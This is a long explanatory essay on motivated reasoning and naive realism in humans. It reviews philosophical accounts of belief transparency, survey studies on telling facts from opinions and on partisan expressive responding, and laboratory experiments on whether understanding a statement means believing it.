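# Motivated belief and taking one's beliefs for facts: the evidence, and whether debiasing can work for whole societies

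## Belief, truth and motivated reasoning: the ideas the evidence relies on

Motivated reasoning is reasoning biased towards a conclusion the reasoner wants to reach. A smoker who finds flaws in every study linking tobacco to cancer, but none in the one study that finds no link, is probably doing this. Psychologists study it alongside naive realism, the assumption that one sees the world as it is and that people who disagree must therefore be uninformed, unreasonable or biased. Attempts to reduce such errors, whether in one person at a time or across a whole population, are called debiasing. Without a few ideas from philosophy and probability theory, it is hard to judge whether any of these attempts work, because some of what looks like closed-mindedness is not a mistake.

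### Why a belief looks like a fact

To find out whether I believe something, I ask whether it is true. Philosophers call this the transparency of belief. A woman asked whether she thinks there will be a third world war, for example, will think about armies and alliances rather than search her mind for a belief. The philosopher Gareth Evans pointed this out in 1982. *Seeing Through Ourselves* (2025), a post on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association (APA), quotes his remark that he must attend to "precisely the same outward phenomena" whether he is asked if he thinks there will be a war or if there will be one.

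Alex Byrne, in his half of Byrne and Boyle's *Self-Knowledge and Transparency* (2011), treats the procedure as an inference with a single premise. From "there will be a war" the thinker concludes "I believe there will be a war". This is a bad argument, since most truths about the world are no evidence of who believes them. But the thinker can hardly go wrong, because anyone who reasons from a premise believes it. The inference works even for beliefs held for bad reasons. A man who expects to meet a beautiful stranger because a fortune-teller told him so still knows that he expects it. The inference fails for other people, since the fact that it is raining is poor evidence that André thinks so.

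Byrne adds in a footnote that knowledge is plausibly just as transparent as belief. People move from "there will be a war" to "I know there will be a war" in the same way as they move to "I believe there will be a war", but the step to knowledge can fail because the premise may be false. They can't tell from the procedure when it has failed. A false belief and knowledge seem the same to the person who has them, since in both cases they look at the world and find it to be a certain way.

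Gertler (2011), in *Self-knowledge and the transparency of belief*, objects that asking oneself whether something is true may create a new belief rather than reveal an existing one. This is a fair worry about self-knowledge, and it applies to opinion surveys too. But it does little to weaken the argument here, because a new belief looks as much like a fact to the person who holds it as an old one does.

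Moore's paradox, named after the philosopher G. E. Moore, also shows this. "It is raining but I do not believe that it is raining" sounds absurd, although it could easily be true. It doesn't sound absurd when someone else says it about me, or when I say it about myself in the past tense. The usual explanation, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes*, is that the speaker contradicts himself even though the sentence is not a contradiction.

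According to the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, other people can rationally believe that a particular belief I hold is false, but I cannot. This matters for any attempt at debiasing. Suppose I think polar bears have white skin, when it is actually black. Evidence about the bears can convince other people that I am mistaken, but if it convinces me, I am no longer mistaken. The entry describes this asymmetry as one that rationality itself imposes. It has nothing to do with what psychologists call the bias blind spot, the tendency to see bias more readily in other people than in oneself.

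### Expecting to be wrong somewhere

Someone who believes each of his claims can still think that some of them are wrong. In the preface to a 1952 textbook, the mathematician R. L. Wilder thanked his colleagues and added that the errors in it were not their fault. He evidently believed the book contained some, and a later reprint included three pages of corrections. *The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) presents this kind of admission as a puzzle. An author believes each statement in her book, but because reviewers found mistakes in her earlier books, she also believes that at least one statement in the new one is false. Those beliefs cannot all be true together, yet she seems more sensible than an author who claims to have made no mistakes.

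Makinson tentatively answered that each of her beliefs is rational but the whole collection is not. He admitted that this had the unwelcome result that she would have to change her mind about something. He later softened his position, and in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* (Makinson, 2012) he accepts that inconsistent beliefs can be rational and asks when it is reasonable to keep them.

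Suppose someone holds 100 independent beliefs, each with 95% confidence, and that this confidence is exactly right. On average, five of the beliefs will be false, and the chance that all of them are true is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If the beliefs tend to be true or false together, the chance that all are true rises, but the expected number of false ones is still five. So this person should keep all hundred beliefs and also be nearly certain that some are wrong, though she cannot say which.

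People who complain that others "take their beliefs for facts" often confuse three different claims. The first is that people take their beliefs to be true. That is part of believing anything, so a study that shows only this has not found an error, and debiasing could not remove it without removing the beliefs themselves. The second and third claims do describe errors. The second is that people are overconfident, so that fewer than 95% of the things they call 95% certain turn out to be true. The third is that people know wishes and loyalties distort judgement but don't correct their own judgements for it.

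Detecting overconfidence requires comparing stated confidence with results. The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) reports a study of 16,559 economic forecasts made since 1968, in which the experts were 53% confident in their accuracy but right 23% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were right about two-thirds of the time. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, writing in Liberty Street Economics, instead compared the size of forecasters' errors with the uncertainty they had stated. They found a mismatch for horizons longer than a year but not for shorter ones. Axios' *Forecasters get more overconfident the further into the future they look* (2024) explains that this mismatch is overconfidence.

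According to Scott Plous's textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, however, expert bridge players, professional oddsmakers and US weather forecasters show little or no overconfidence. All of them get regular feedback on their judgements, but feedback alone can't explain the difference, because the economic forecasters got it too. Still, these exceptions show that overconfidence doesn't simply follow from having beliefs.

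### Wishes, and bias without wishes

The modern account of how wishes affect reasoning comes from the psychologist Ziva Kunda. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) distinguishes the motive to reach the true answer, whatever it is (an accuracy motive), from the motive to reach one particular answer (a directional motive). Kunda argued that both affect which memories, rules and strategies people use. Someone who wants accuracy picks the ones that seem most appropriate, while someone who wants a particular answer picks the ones most likely to lead to it.

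Experimenters create an accuracy motive by giving people more reason to avoid mistakes without making any answer more attractive, for instance by telling them that they will have to justify their judgments to others. In a simulated murder trial, people who expected to justify their verdict gave less undue weight to whatever evidence came first, but only if they were told before they saw the evidence. Caring about accuracy doesn't always help. In another experiment that Kunda reviews, people who expected to defend their predictions thought harder but let irrelevant information sway them more.

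Directional motives also have limits. People who want to believe something try to build a case for it that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and if they can't, they often give way. A student who wants to believe that she will do well may remember her past successes better than her failures, and may come up with a theory about why her personality suits academic work. She does not notice that she also knows things that would support the opposite conclusion. Kunda borrows the phrase "illusion of objectivity" for this. Transparency makes the illusion hard to break, because the student would naturally check her belief by looking at the evidence again, and the evidence she remembers is already skewed in its favor.

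Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) note in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* that most researchers now use "motivated reasoning" only for cases where a directional motive dominates. They also treat the directional motive and the accuracy motive as separate quantities rather than opposite ends of one scale, so a person can strongly want to know the truth while also strongly wanting it to be good news.

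Confirmation bias often accompanies motivated reasoning but is distinct from it. It means seeking, noticing or trusting evidence for what one already believes more than evidence against it, whether or not one wants the belief to be true. *Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998) describes the standard demonstration, a puzzle that Peter Wason devised in 1960 in which people have no stake in the answer. The experimenter shows them the numbers 2-4-6 and asks them to discover the rule behind them by proposing other triplets. Many guess "successive even numbers" and test the guess with more successive even numbers. If the real rule is "any numbers increasing in size", all of these triplets fit it, so the tests don't reveal that the guess is wrong.

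Norman Wetherick objected to this result in 1962, arguing that one cannot tell from a triplet what the person proposing it had in mind. Someone who tries 3-5-7 may be looking for support for "numbers increasing by two", or may be trying to rule out "even numbers".

The difficulty is worse outside the laboratory, because people tend to want their existing beliefs to be true. A partisan who dismisses a study that favors the other side may do so because the conclusion is unwelcome or because it seems unlikely. In the 1970s critics argued that prior beliefs alone could explain every supposed demonstration of motivated reasoning. Hutmacher and colleagues think that desires and prior beliefs usually both contribute, and that ordinary study designs cannot separate their effects.

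### What evidence should do to a belief

Calling a reaction to evidence biased requires a standard for an unbiased reaction. The usual standard is Bayesian updating, which means revising the probability of a claim in light of evidence, following the rules of probability. It needs two inputs. The prior belief is how probable a person thinks the claim is before seeing the evidence. The likelihood ratio is how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

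If a claim has a prior probability of 30%, we would expect 30 of 100 such claims to be true and 70 to be false. Evidence that is three times as likely when a claim is true as when it is false might turn up for 60% of the true claims, which is 18, and 20% of the false ones, which is 14. Of the 32 claims with this evidence, 18 are true, so the probability should rise from 30% to 56%. Rates of 30% and 10% would give the same answer, because only the ratio matters. Nickerson reports that people often ask how well the evidence fits the claim but forget to ask how well it would fit if the claim were false.

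If one person starts at 5% and another at 80%, the same evidence should move them to about 14% and 92%. Both have updated correctly, but they are slightly further apart than before. So if two people still disagree after seeing the same facts, that doesn't prove either of them is biased.

A wish can influence a belief by changing the likelihood ratio a person assigns to the evidence. Someone at 30% who hopes the claim is false may decide that the evidence is worthless, treat the ratio as 1 and stay at 30%. Someone who also starts at 30% but hopes the claim is true may treat the ratio as 9 and arrive at 79%. Both do the arithmetic correctly, but the problem is in the ratios they use, and outside artificial tasks it is rarely obvious what the right ratio is.

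Trials of debiasing methods usually report a standardised effect size, d or g, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. If trained people average 55 on a test, untrained people average 50 and the standard deviation is 10, then d is 0.5. If the scores also follow a bell curve, the average trained person scores higher than about 69% of untrained people.

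### How the question of scale arose

The first major review of remedies was *Debiasing* (1982), by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff. It looked at attempts to reduce overconfidence and hindsight bias, the tendency, after learning that an event happened, to see it as more predictable than it was. Fischhoff modelled his approach on destructive testing, in which engineers push a design until it breaks. Researchers would likewise try to break a bias in order to improve judgement.

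Most attempts to reduce the biases failed, and some of the apparent successes were doubtful. Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein observe in *Categorical Confidence* that few procedures had reduced overconfidence, and that those few may only have suggested to people how to change their answers. An overconfident person who learns to subtract ten points from every confidence estimate will score better without getting better at judging what she knows.

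The 1982 chapter's distinction between faults in the person and faults in the task proved more lasting, and Soll, Milkman and Payne (2016) later built their own classification on it. The remedy for a fault in the person is training or tools, while a fault in the task can be addressed by redesigning the task. This matters a great deal in practice for a whole society, because training has to reach people one by one, whereas a redesigned procedure works on everyone who uses it.

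In 2009, Lilienfeld, Ammirati and Landfield called for debiasing the public at large in *Giving Debiasing Away*. They complained that psychologists had been far better at cataloguing biases than at correcting them. A database search in June 2008 found 1,211 references for "cognitive bias" or its plural and 158 for "debias" or "debiasing". They argued that confirmation bias contributes to ideological extremism, which contributes to conflict, and that finding debiasing methods that worked and applying them "on a grand scale" might be psychology's most important contribution to reducing both. They wanted people to understand the opinions they reject, but not to regard all opinions as equally valid.

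The ambition went well beyond the evidence. Lilienfeld and colleagues support the link from bias to extremism with examples such as Nazi schooling and the book-buying habits of American partisans, but they cite no trial in which reducing bias made anyone less extreme. They openly acknowledge that people who think themselves unbiased see no reason to take part. Critical thinking learned on one kind of problem often fails to carry over to another, and people may need repeated training to keep its benefits. Remedies can also backfire. In studies of hindsight bias, people who had to list many ways that events could have gone differently found it hard, and became more certain that the actual outcome had been inevitable.

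The paper asks whether psychologists can debias a substantial number of people and whether doing so would reduce conflict, but says that neither question was close to being answered.

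## Surveys: do people take opinions for facts, and do they mean their answers?

To test whether people take opinions for facts, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, asked Americans in 2018 to sort ten statements into factual statements and opinions. Pew called a statement factual if objective evidence could prove or disprove it, and an opinion if it depended on the values of the person making it. "President Barack Obama was born in the United States" is factual, while "Democracy is the greatest form of government" is an opinion. A factual statement can be false, as "2 + 2 = 22" is. Respondents sorted the statements correctly 69.3% of the time. Guessing would have been right half the time, as Mettler and Mondak (2024) point out in *Fact-opinion differentiation*.

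### Guesswork and partisanship

In March 2019, Mettler and Mondak asked 2,500 Americans to sort the same ten statements and two more. The average respondent sorted 59.9% of the twelve correctly, and 45.7% of respondents got six or fewer right, which is no better than chance. If everyone had guessed at random, about 61% would have scored that low.

Some of the low scorers, though, were favoring their own party rather than guessing. Six of the twelve statements suit Democrats and six suit Republicans, and each set contains three factual statements and three opinions. So someone who calls every statement that suits their own party a fact, and every other statement an opinion, will get exactly six right. To tell these people from the guessers, Mettler and Mondak gave each respondent two scores. The accuracy score is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by twelve,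 so nine right answers give a score of 50%. Anyone with six or fewer right gets zero. The partisan error score is calculated the same way, but counts answers that favor the respondent's own party instead of right answers. Whatever remains after these two scores is error from other causes, mostly guessing.

The average scores were 26.9% for accuracy, 28.5% for partisan error and 44.6% for other error. These are not shares of respondents, and luck inflates the first two, since guessing alone would produce about 11% on each. Even so, partisanship shaped the answers about as much as real understanding did.

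People sorted more accurately if they knew more about government and current events, had more education, or scored higher on a measure of cognitive ability. But nearly all of their advantage came from guessing less. Partisan error hardly changed, rising slightly with knowledge and falling very slightly with education and ability.

The two kinds of error likely have different causes. A person who guesses doesn't know what kind of claim she is looking at, and learning about politics helps with that. Partisan error grows with the gap between how warmly people rate their own party's leaders and the other side's, and civics lessons may not change those feelings. Political knowledge may help people make partisan errors, because they have to know which answer suits their party. All of this comes from comparing different people in a single survey, so it can't show how more education would affect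 any one of them.

### What people mean by "fact"

Thomas Firey, writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, disputes Pew's classifications. He argues that evidence can bear on all five statements that Pew classed as opinions. Economists study whether a $15 minimum wage would help the economy, for example, and their disagreement doesn't make the question a matter of taste. He also objects to Pew classing as factual the statement that the Islamic State (ISIS) lost "a significant portion" of its territory in 2017, because people can disagree about what is significant.

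Mettler and Mondak now regard the ISIS statement as borderline, but they add that only seven of the 129 respondents who sorted the other eleven statements correctly called it an opinion. That shows that people who grasp Pew's distinction apply it as Pew does, but not that the distinction is a good one. Firey has a point about the minimum wage, because calling an increase "essential" for the economy is at least partly a prediction of what would happen without it.

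A bigger problem is that respondents may not know what the researchers mean by "fact". The researchers mean a claim that evidence could settle, while in everyday speech the word means a true claim. Pew asked people who called a statement factual whether it was accurate, and people who called it an opinion whether they agreed with it. The answers, reported in *Americans overwhelmingly see statements they think are factual as accurate* (Mitchell, Gottfried and colleagues, 2018), suggest that many had the everyday meaning in mind. Of those who wrongly called "Democracy is the greatest form of government" factual, 92% said it was accurate. Pew also included the true factual statement that Social Security, Medicare and Medicaid make up the largest part of the federal budget. Of those who called it an opinion, 82% disagreed with it. Some people did understand the researchers' meaning, since 37%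 of those who called the budget statement factual also thought it was wrong.

Pew's factual statements were all true, so a false one that Mettler and Mondak added makes a better test: "The Earth is between 5,000 and 10,000 years old." Evidence can settle this claim, yet only 26% of respondents called it a statement of fact. Mettler and Mondak suspect that many of the others thought people who say this are wrong but entitled to their opinion. Anyone who uses "fact" to mean "truth" would also call it an opinion. The scoring adds to the problem by treating the statement as one that suits Republicans. A Democrat who calls it an opinion, meaning only that it is false, gets closer to a positive score for partisan error.

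As the previous section explained, to believe something is to take it as true. Someone who calls the claims she accepts "facts" and the claims she rejects "opinions" may only have misunderstood the question. If people read the question this way, Democrats and Republicans would sort the statements differently even if they were all fair-minded, because they accept different claims.

Graham and Yair (2025), in *Less Partisan but No More Competent*, tested a related suspicion, that people use the sorting question to express what they think of the statement. They compare this to diners rating a restaurant with excellent food and terrible service. Some who can rate only the food will mark it down because of the service, but they will rate it more fairly if they can complain about the service first. Graham and Yair ran four online surveys, two in the United States in 2021 and two in Israel in 2022,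 with 10,614 respondents in all. Before the sorting question, they asked a randomly chosen group of respondents whether they agreed with the statement or thought it accurate.

The extra question narrowed the gap between political opponents' answers in all four surveys, and the change was statistically significant in three. Graham and Yair calculate that the usual method inflates partisan gaps by about 50-60% in the United States and about 30% in Israel. So if the real gap in an American survey were ten percentage points, the usual method would show fifteen or sixteen.

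Yet people became no better at sorting facts from opinions, which surprised Graham and Yair. They explain it by two effects that cancel out. Suppose a Republican knows that evidence can settle the statement "Obama was born in the United States", but calls it an opinion because he dislikes Obama. If he can first say that he thinks the statement is inaccurate, he may then sort it correctly. Graham and Yair call this hidden knowledge. A Democrat who has never understood the distinction may call the same statement a fact because she agrees with it. Once she has said that she agrees, she has to guess, and may get it wrong. They call this hidden ignorance.

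If the extra question had worked by making it clear that the sorting question wasn't about agreement, people would probably have sorted better afterwards, and they didn't. It seems that many people have only a weak grasp of the distinction, and that partisan answers partly hide this.

### How people see their own objectivity

Researchers can avoid confusion over the word "fact" by asking people about their own judgment instead. In the 1990s, the psychologists Lee Ross and Andrew Ward described naive realism as three assumptions, which *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder* (Pronin, Gilovich and Ross, 2004) explains. People assume that they see things as they really are. They expect other reasonable people with the same information to see things the same way. When others don't, people blame the disagreement on something about those others, such as selfishness, pressure from friends or brainwashing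 by the media. In everyday matters this leads to little more than minor quarrels, for example over the thermostat, but in politics it can make every opponent look dishonest or foolish.

People will admit that they have been biased in the past, and even that they might be biased now, but they check for bias by introspection, which is unreliable. A manager might wonder whether she supports a colleague's plan only because she likes the colleague. She thinks the plan over again, finds good reasons for it and concludes that she is being fair. But the processes that bias a judgment mostly run outside awareness, so she would probably find good reasons either way. Pronin and colleagues call her trust in this check the introspection illusion. If a rival searched his conscience and declared himself unbiased, she would not trust his check and would look instead at what he stood to gain. This difference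 in trust leads to the bias blind spot, the tendency to see bias more readily in others than in oneself.

The best-known evidence for the blind spot comes from a questionnaire that gave Stanford undergraduates short descriptions of various biases, such as taking credit for successes while blaming failures on circumstances. The students rated how much they and the "average American" showed each bias, and on the whole they saw more bias in the average American. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Stanford students may well be less prone to some of these biases than the average American, and a questionnaire like this can't show how biased anyone really is.

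A study by Epley and Dunning, which Pronin and colleagues also describe, gets around the problem by comparing what people predict with what they do. Participants predicted how they and the average student would behave in situations such as a campus charity drive that sold flowers. They expected self-interest to affect other students a good deal and themselves hardly at all. They were broadly right about the others but wrong about themselves. In other research, people have been too cynical about others and, for instance, overestimated how much money would sway potential blood donors. So the blind spot can come from too kind a view of oneself, too harsh a view of other people, or both.

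Naive realists expect anyone with the same information to agree with them, but they may not notice how much information they lack. In *The illusion of information adequacy*, Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) gave 1,261 people a hypothetical scenario, some with the full information and others with only about half of it. They argue that people rarely ask what they might not know, and so assume they know enough. Someone with half the information will then find it hard to see how a reasonable person could disagree.

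People may also assume that their opponents have heard what they have heard. *Political polarization* describes a Hong Kong survey about news stories that favored either the democracy movement or the establishment. Pro-democracy respondents called their own side's stories "common knowledge" 71.3% of the time, while pro-establishment respondents said this of the same stories only 38.8% of the time. Very few people gave the more careful answer that most people on their own side had heard a story. But pro-establishment respondents had heard of the pro-democracy stories 73.2% of the time, so the pro-democracy respondents were less mistaken than they seem.

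### Biases that people approve of

*People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning* (Cusimano and Lombrozo, 2023) found that people sometimes admit to holding a belief without good evidence, which they would not do if they always thought themselves objective. In two surveys, 347 Americans reported whether they believed claims such as "God exists", "people have free will" and "genetically modified foods are safe to eat", how strong their evidence was, and whether believing each claim would make them better or more helpful people. One survey measured evidence using Kunda's idea of a dispassionate observer. Respondents imagined telling a perfectly logical and open-minded listener everything they knew, then estimated how likely the listener would consider the claim to be true.

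People usually followed the evidence as they saw it, believing 90% of the claims they thought their evidence favored and 17% of the rest. But among the fifth of claims with the greatest moral benefits, they believed 43% of those they thought their evidence did not favor, and generally felt justified in doing so. The 43% includes cases in which people thought the evidence was evenly balanced rather than against the claim. Beliefs that would merely make life easier or more pleasant showed no such pattern.

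These surveys can't show whether people notice a bias while it is affecting them. Cusimano and Lombrozo tested this with two real studies of restaurant tipping in Houston from the 1990s. The studies used very similar methods, but one found that white customers left larger tips than non-white customers and the other found no difference. Some of the 1,070 participants read only about the methods and aims of one study, while others also read its results. Participants who learned that the study had found a racial difference rated its quality at 3.49 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.84 among those who hadn't seen the result. Ratings of the other study were almost the same whether or not participants knew it had found no difference.

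Prior beliefs don't explain this well, because most people had no firm view about tipping and, in a pilot survey, tended to guess that Black customers tipped less, which was the finding that participants marked down. (A later section describes other experiments that separate wishes from prior beliefs.) Participants also seemed to know what they were doing, since those who had read the unwelcome result were the most likely to say that their views about racial disrespect had influenced their assessment. Across all participants, 74% thought that such views had influenced them by the right amount.

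In a further experiment with 700 people, 70% accepted the finding of no racial difference, but only 53% accepted the finding of a difference. Those who rejected the difference thought concern for respect had affected them about as much as it affected other participants, so this group did not show the blind spot. Those who accepted the difference still thought other people were more biased than themselves. Across the whole experiment, participants thought others were more prone to wishful thinking than themselves.

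So naive realism has limits, at least where morality is involved. People also hold each other to moral standards of belief. Cusimano and Lombrozo's earlier review, *Reconciling scientific and commonsense values to improve reasoning* (2021), describes a groom whose evidence gave him a 70% chance of divorce. Participants thought he was more justified in putting the chance at zero. This is a problem for any debiasing program that teaches people to notice their biases and leaves them to make the corrections, because someone who thinks loyalty to a spouse is a good reason to ignore the odds does not need the bias pointed out. Cusimano and Lombrozo suggest that teachers may first have to persuade people that impartial reasoning is worth having.

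### Paying people to be accurate

So far, most of these studies treat people's answers as what they really believe. But people may know better than their answers suggest. Researchers call it expressive responding when people give survey answers more partisan than their actual perceptions.

The clearest cases involve questions that hardly anyone could get wrong by accident. After Donald Trump claimed that his 2017 inauguration had drawn a larger crowd than Obama's, researchers showed Americans a photograph of each crowd and asked which crowd was bigger. Obama's was plainly bigger, but about 15% of Republicans chose Trump's, compared with 4% of Democrats. After voting by mail became a partisan issue in 2020, many Florida Republicans who usually voted by mail said in a survey that they usually voted in person.

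Few questions are as clear as these. More often, researchers offer randomly chosen respondents a small payment for each correct answer and see whether the gap between Democrats and Republicans shrinks. Others simply ask for honest answers, or let people express their opinion first, as Graham and Yair did. Since 2004 researchers have run at least 44 American studies of expressive responding, with about 71,000 respondents. On average, Democrats' and Republicans' answers differ by 19% of the scale, and these methods reduce the gap to about 14%. Payment reduces the gap by about a third, while asking for honesty or letting people express their opinion first usually has a much smaller effect.

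The true amount of expressive responding may be greater, since a small payment won't stop everyone. But the gap between partisans was modest to begin with, even though researchers chose questions on which they expected partisans to disagree. Across questions, the average answers of Democrats and Republicans had a correlation of 0.81 before anyone tried to reduce the bias.

Payment can also change which news people believe. In four experiments, 3,364 Americans judged whether political headlines were true, and some could earn up to a dollar for judging most of the headlines correctly. Payment reduced the partisan difference in belief by about 30%. In the first experiment, the average score rose only from 10.4 to 11.0 out of 16. Most of the improvement came from true headlines that favored the other party. People accepted 52% of these with payment and 38% without it. Payment did not make them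 better at rejecting false headlines.

Paying people gives them no information about whether a headline is true, so many of them must have been able to judge better than they usually did. Some may have guessed what the fact-checkers would say, although few admitted to this. In the last experiment, one group was not paid but read that most people value accuracy and that they would get feedback on their answers. This group accepted 44% of the true headlines that favored the other party, compared with 35% in the group that got neither money nor these messages and 49% in the group that could earn money. The messages alone did not significantly improve discernment, the ability to rate true claims above false ones.

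### Bets on the future

Paying people for correct answers gives them a reason to look the answers up, so some researchers ask questions whose answers nobody can know yet. *When Talk Isn't Cheap* (Rholes and Wabitsch, 2026) asked Americans to forecast inflation over the next year, in September 2024 and again in March 2025, after Trump had returned to office. Some respondents would receive a fixed $4 after a year, while others could earn up to $10, depending on how accurate their forecasts were.

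Among people on the fixed payment, the average Democrat's inflation forecast rose from 1.72% before the election to 11.62% after Trump took office, while the average Republican's fell from 6.02% to -2.12%, which would mean falling prices. When people were paid for accuracy, the gap between the parties shrank by about 70%, and their average forecasts no longer differed by a statistically significant amount. Rholes and Wabitsch conclude that most of the disagreement is "cheap talk", meaning answers that people give because being wrong costs them nothing.

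Graham, however, found almost no expressive responding in a similar experiment, which Dolan (2025) reports in *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*. In April and May 2025, he asked more than 2,800 Americans to predict official figures for economic growth, unemployment and inflation that the government had not yet released. Some could win $2 for a correct prediction. These people seemed to try harder, since they took longer and looked up more information, but the difference between the parties did not shrink by a statistically significant amount. Republicans were more positive about the economy than Democrats by 0.44 standard deviations without the bonus and 0.38 with it.

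Both experiments took place at least partly in the spring of 2025 and recruited people through the same online platform. It is not clear why their results differ so much. One possible reason is that they asked different questions. Nobody seriously trying to be right would predict inflation of 11.62% or -2.12%, so the forecasts in the Rholes and Wabitsch study had a long way to move once money was at stake. Graham's respondents started closer together. People may also have looked up professional forecasts. They cannot look up the answer to a question about the future, but they can find an expert's guess, and Democrats and Republicans who copy the same guess will agree whatever they believe. The payments also differed in size, though the few studies that vary payment size have not shown convincingly that larger payments have larger effects.

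People's own explanations suggest that some of the disagreement about inflation is sincere. Binder, Couture and Smit also found that Republicans expected much lower inflation than Democrats after Trump took office. When asked what they had in mind, people mainly mentioned tariffs and Trump himself. Those who expect tariffs to raise prices have a reason for their forecasts, even if they exaggerate them, while those who think mainly of Trump may be basing their forecasts on how they feel about him.

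### Misreporting or biased inference

That last kind of answer shows how hard expressive responding is to interpret. Suppose a Democrat in 2025 has noticed that local shops are busy and that her brother found a job quickly. A pollster asks her how the economy is doing, and she answers "badly". She may be misreporting, saying this to criticize the president although she believes the economy is doing well. Or she may have no settled view and conclude on the spot that the economy must be doing badly, because she thinks of the president before she thinks of the shops and her brother. In that case she means what she says, but her inference is biased.

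Payment could change her answer in both cases. She loses money if she gives a false answer, but she also has a reason to think longer and remember her brother's new job. So a smaller gap when people are paid doesn't show that they were lying when they weren't paid. This is a weakness in the "cheap talk" interpretation of the inflation forecasts.

Knowing who responds most to these methods doesn't identify the mechanism either. Both explanations predict that strong partisans should respond more, since they have more motive both to cheer for their side and to reason in its favor. Educated people should also respond more, because they know which answers help their party. The 44 American studies show no clear sign of either pattern.

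Some researchers have designed experiments to separate the two explanations. One method is to mention the payment only after people have read the question. By then they have begun to form a belief, so the money mainly discourages them from misreporting it. This works only once per survey, because people then expect to be paid for the next question too. Another method is to let people choose what information to consult before they answer. Payment did not change their choices, which counts somewhat against biased inference. In the experiment that Dolan reports, Graham asked people to write down their thoughts before predicting the economic figures. The bonus did not make their reasoning noticeably more balanced.

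Answers about the photographs of the inauguration crowds show that some people misreport what they believe, but nobody knows how common this is in surveys generally. Training people to reason well wouldn't help those who misreport, because they already know better. Such training is meant for people who make biased inferences, and they probably make them outside surveys too. Their unpaid survey answers may predict their votes better than answers they are paid to get right, since nobody pays voters to be accurate.

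## Laboratory studies of how a statement comes to seem true

Surveys measure beliefs that people have already formed. In laboratory experiments, researchers can start with a statement that no participant has encountered before and test what makes people call it true. Most of these experiments use trivia or nonsense, so the participants have no reason to want any particular answer.

### Does understanding a sentence mean believing it?

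Descartes thought that people first understand an idea and then decide whether to accept it. Spinoza thought that understanding an idea includes accepting it, so that rejecting it takes a further step. Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, compare the two accounts to two libraries. In the Cartesian library, the librarian puts a red tag on fiction and a blue tag on nonfiction, so a book without a tag is one she hasn't checked yet. In the Spinozan library, she tags only the fiction. This saves work, but a novel she hasn't checked yet looks just like nonfiction.

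Both systems give the same answers if the librarian has time to finish. If someone interrupts her before she tags a new book, the Cartesian librarian will say that she doesn't know what the book is, while the Spinozan librarian will take it for nonfiction. If Spinoza was right, debiasing training can't teach anyone to suspend judgment, and can at best help people reject false claims sooner.

Gilbert and colleagues told 35 students they would learn Hopi vocabulary, but the words were invented. A sentence such as "A twyrin is a doctor" appeared for eight seconds, and after a pause the word "true" or "false" usually followed. On some trials a tone sounded almost immediately after that word, and the student had to press a button as quickly as possible. At the end, the students tried to recall which sentences were true. Without the interruption, they correctly identified 55% of both the true and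 the false sentences. With it, they identified 58% of the true sentences but only 35% of the false ones, as Spinoza's account predicts.

A second experiment used videos of smiling men, some of whom were supposedly faking their happiness. When students were interrupted, they correctly identified 35% of the fake smiles instead of 65%, but they did no worse on the genuine ones. Telling them in advance that the next smile was fake made no difference, which suggested that people cannot choose to start from doubt. In a third experiment, students learned about an imaginary animal called a glark. Speed-reading a false sentence about glarks made them more likely to call it true about ten seconds later. In *You can't not believe everything you read* (1993), Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone studied more serious judgments. People who were distracted while reading false information about a criminal defendant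 tended to believe it when they chose the defendant's sentence.

The original experiments were small. Each student in the Hopi experiment saw only two false sentences with an interruption. The fall in correct answers was statistically significant, but the rise in the share of false sentences that students called true, from 21% to 33%, was just short of significance.

Guessing is a bigger problem. Suppose students see 100 true and 100 false sentences, remember the verdict for 40 of each, and guess "true" for half of the rest. They will get 70 of each right. Now suppose an interruption reduces what they remember to 30 of each and also makes them guess "true" for 40 of every 70 they don't remember. They will still get 70 of the true sentences right, but only 60 of the false ones. This looks like support for the Spinozan account, even though memory for both kinds of verdict has declined equally.

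Gilbert and colleagues had considered whether guessing could explain their results, and pointed out that when students misjudged sentences they had never seen, they called them false more often than true. However, someone who remembers a sentence but not its verdict may guess differently from someone who doesn't remember the sentence. Lena Nadarevic and Edgar Erdfelder repeated the interruption procedure and used a statistical model to separate memory from guessing, as the Psychonomic Society's *How do we decide what's true or false?* describes. With trivia, interruption weakened memory for both "true" and "false" verdicts. With the invented Hopi words, the raw answers resembled Gilbert's, but after the correction for guessing, interruption had weakened memory only for "true" verdicts, the opposite of what Spinoza's account predicts. In both experiments, interrupted people guessed "true"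 more often.

The Hopi result doesn't quite fit the Cartesian account either, since interruption should have weakened memory for both verdicts. Perhaps people remember whichever verdict is useful, since a true translation teaches them a word while a false one teaches them almost nothing. Nadarevic and Bell (2024), in *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims*, ran a further test with 208 people, using an analysis plan they had published in advance. Participants saw product claims with a green badge for true or a red badge for false. They remembered both kinds of badge about equally well, whether most claims were true or false, which supports the Cartesian account.

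People can also quickly reject a claim that they know to be wrong. They can recognize "soft soap is edible" as false even when distracted. *More than true or false* describes a task in which people read a sentence and say only whether its last word is spelled correctly. They take longer to say yes when the sentence is false. Similar delays occur when people check the grammar of opinions they disagree with, such as "The Internet has made people more sociable", even though nobody has asked them to evaluate the opinion.

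Gilbert's strong claim, that nobody can understand a sentence without believing it, has not held up well. There is better support for the weaker claim that people tend to judge a statement true when they are unsure.

### Presuming that people are honest

The communication researcher Timothy Levine built a theory around this leaning, called truth-default theory. It holds that people presume others are honest, usually without considering the alternative, until something triggers doubt, such as an obvious motive to lie or a story that contradicts known facts. This works well when most speech is honest. People are about as good as a coin at detecting lies, so if five statements in a hundred are lies, someone who believes everything makes five mistakes, while someone who tries to judge each statement makes about fifty. The presumption becomes costly in places where lies are common. It can also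 survive an explicit warning, since Pantazi, Kissine and Klein (2018), in *The Power of the Truth Bias*, cite several studies in which people based judgments on information they knew to be false. (A later section covers how corrected claims persist.)

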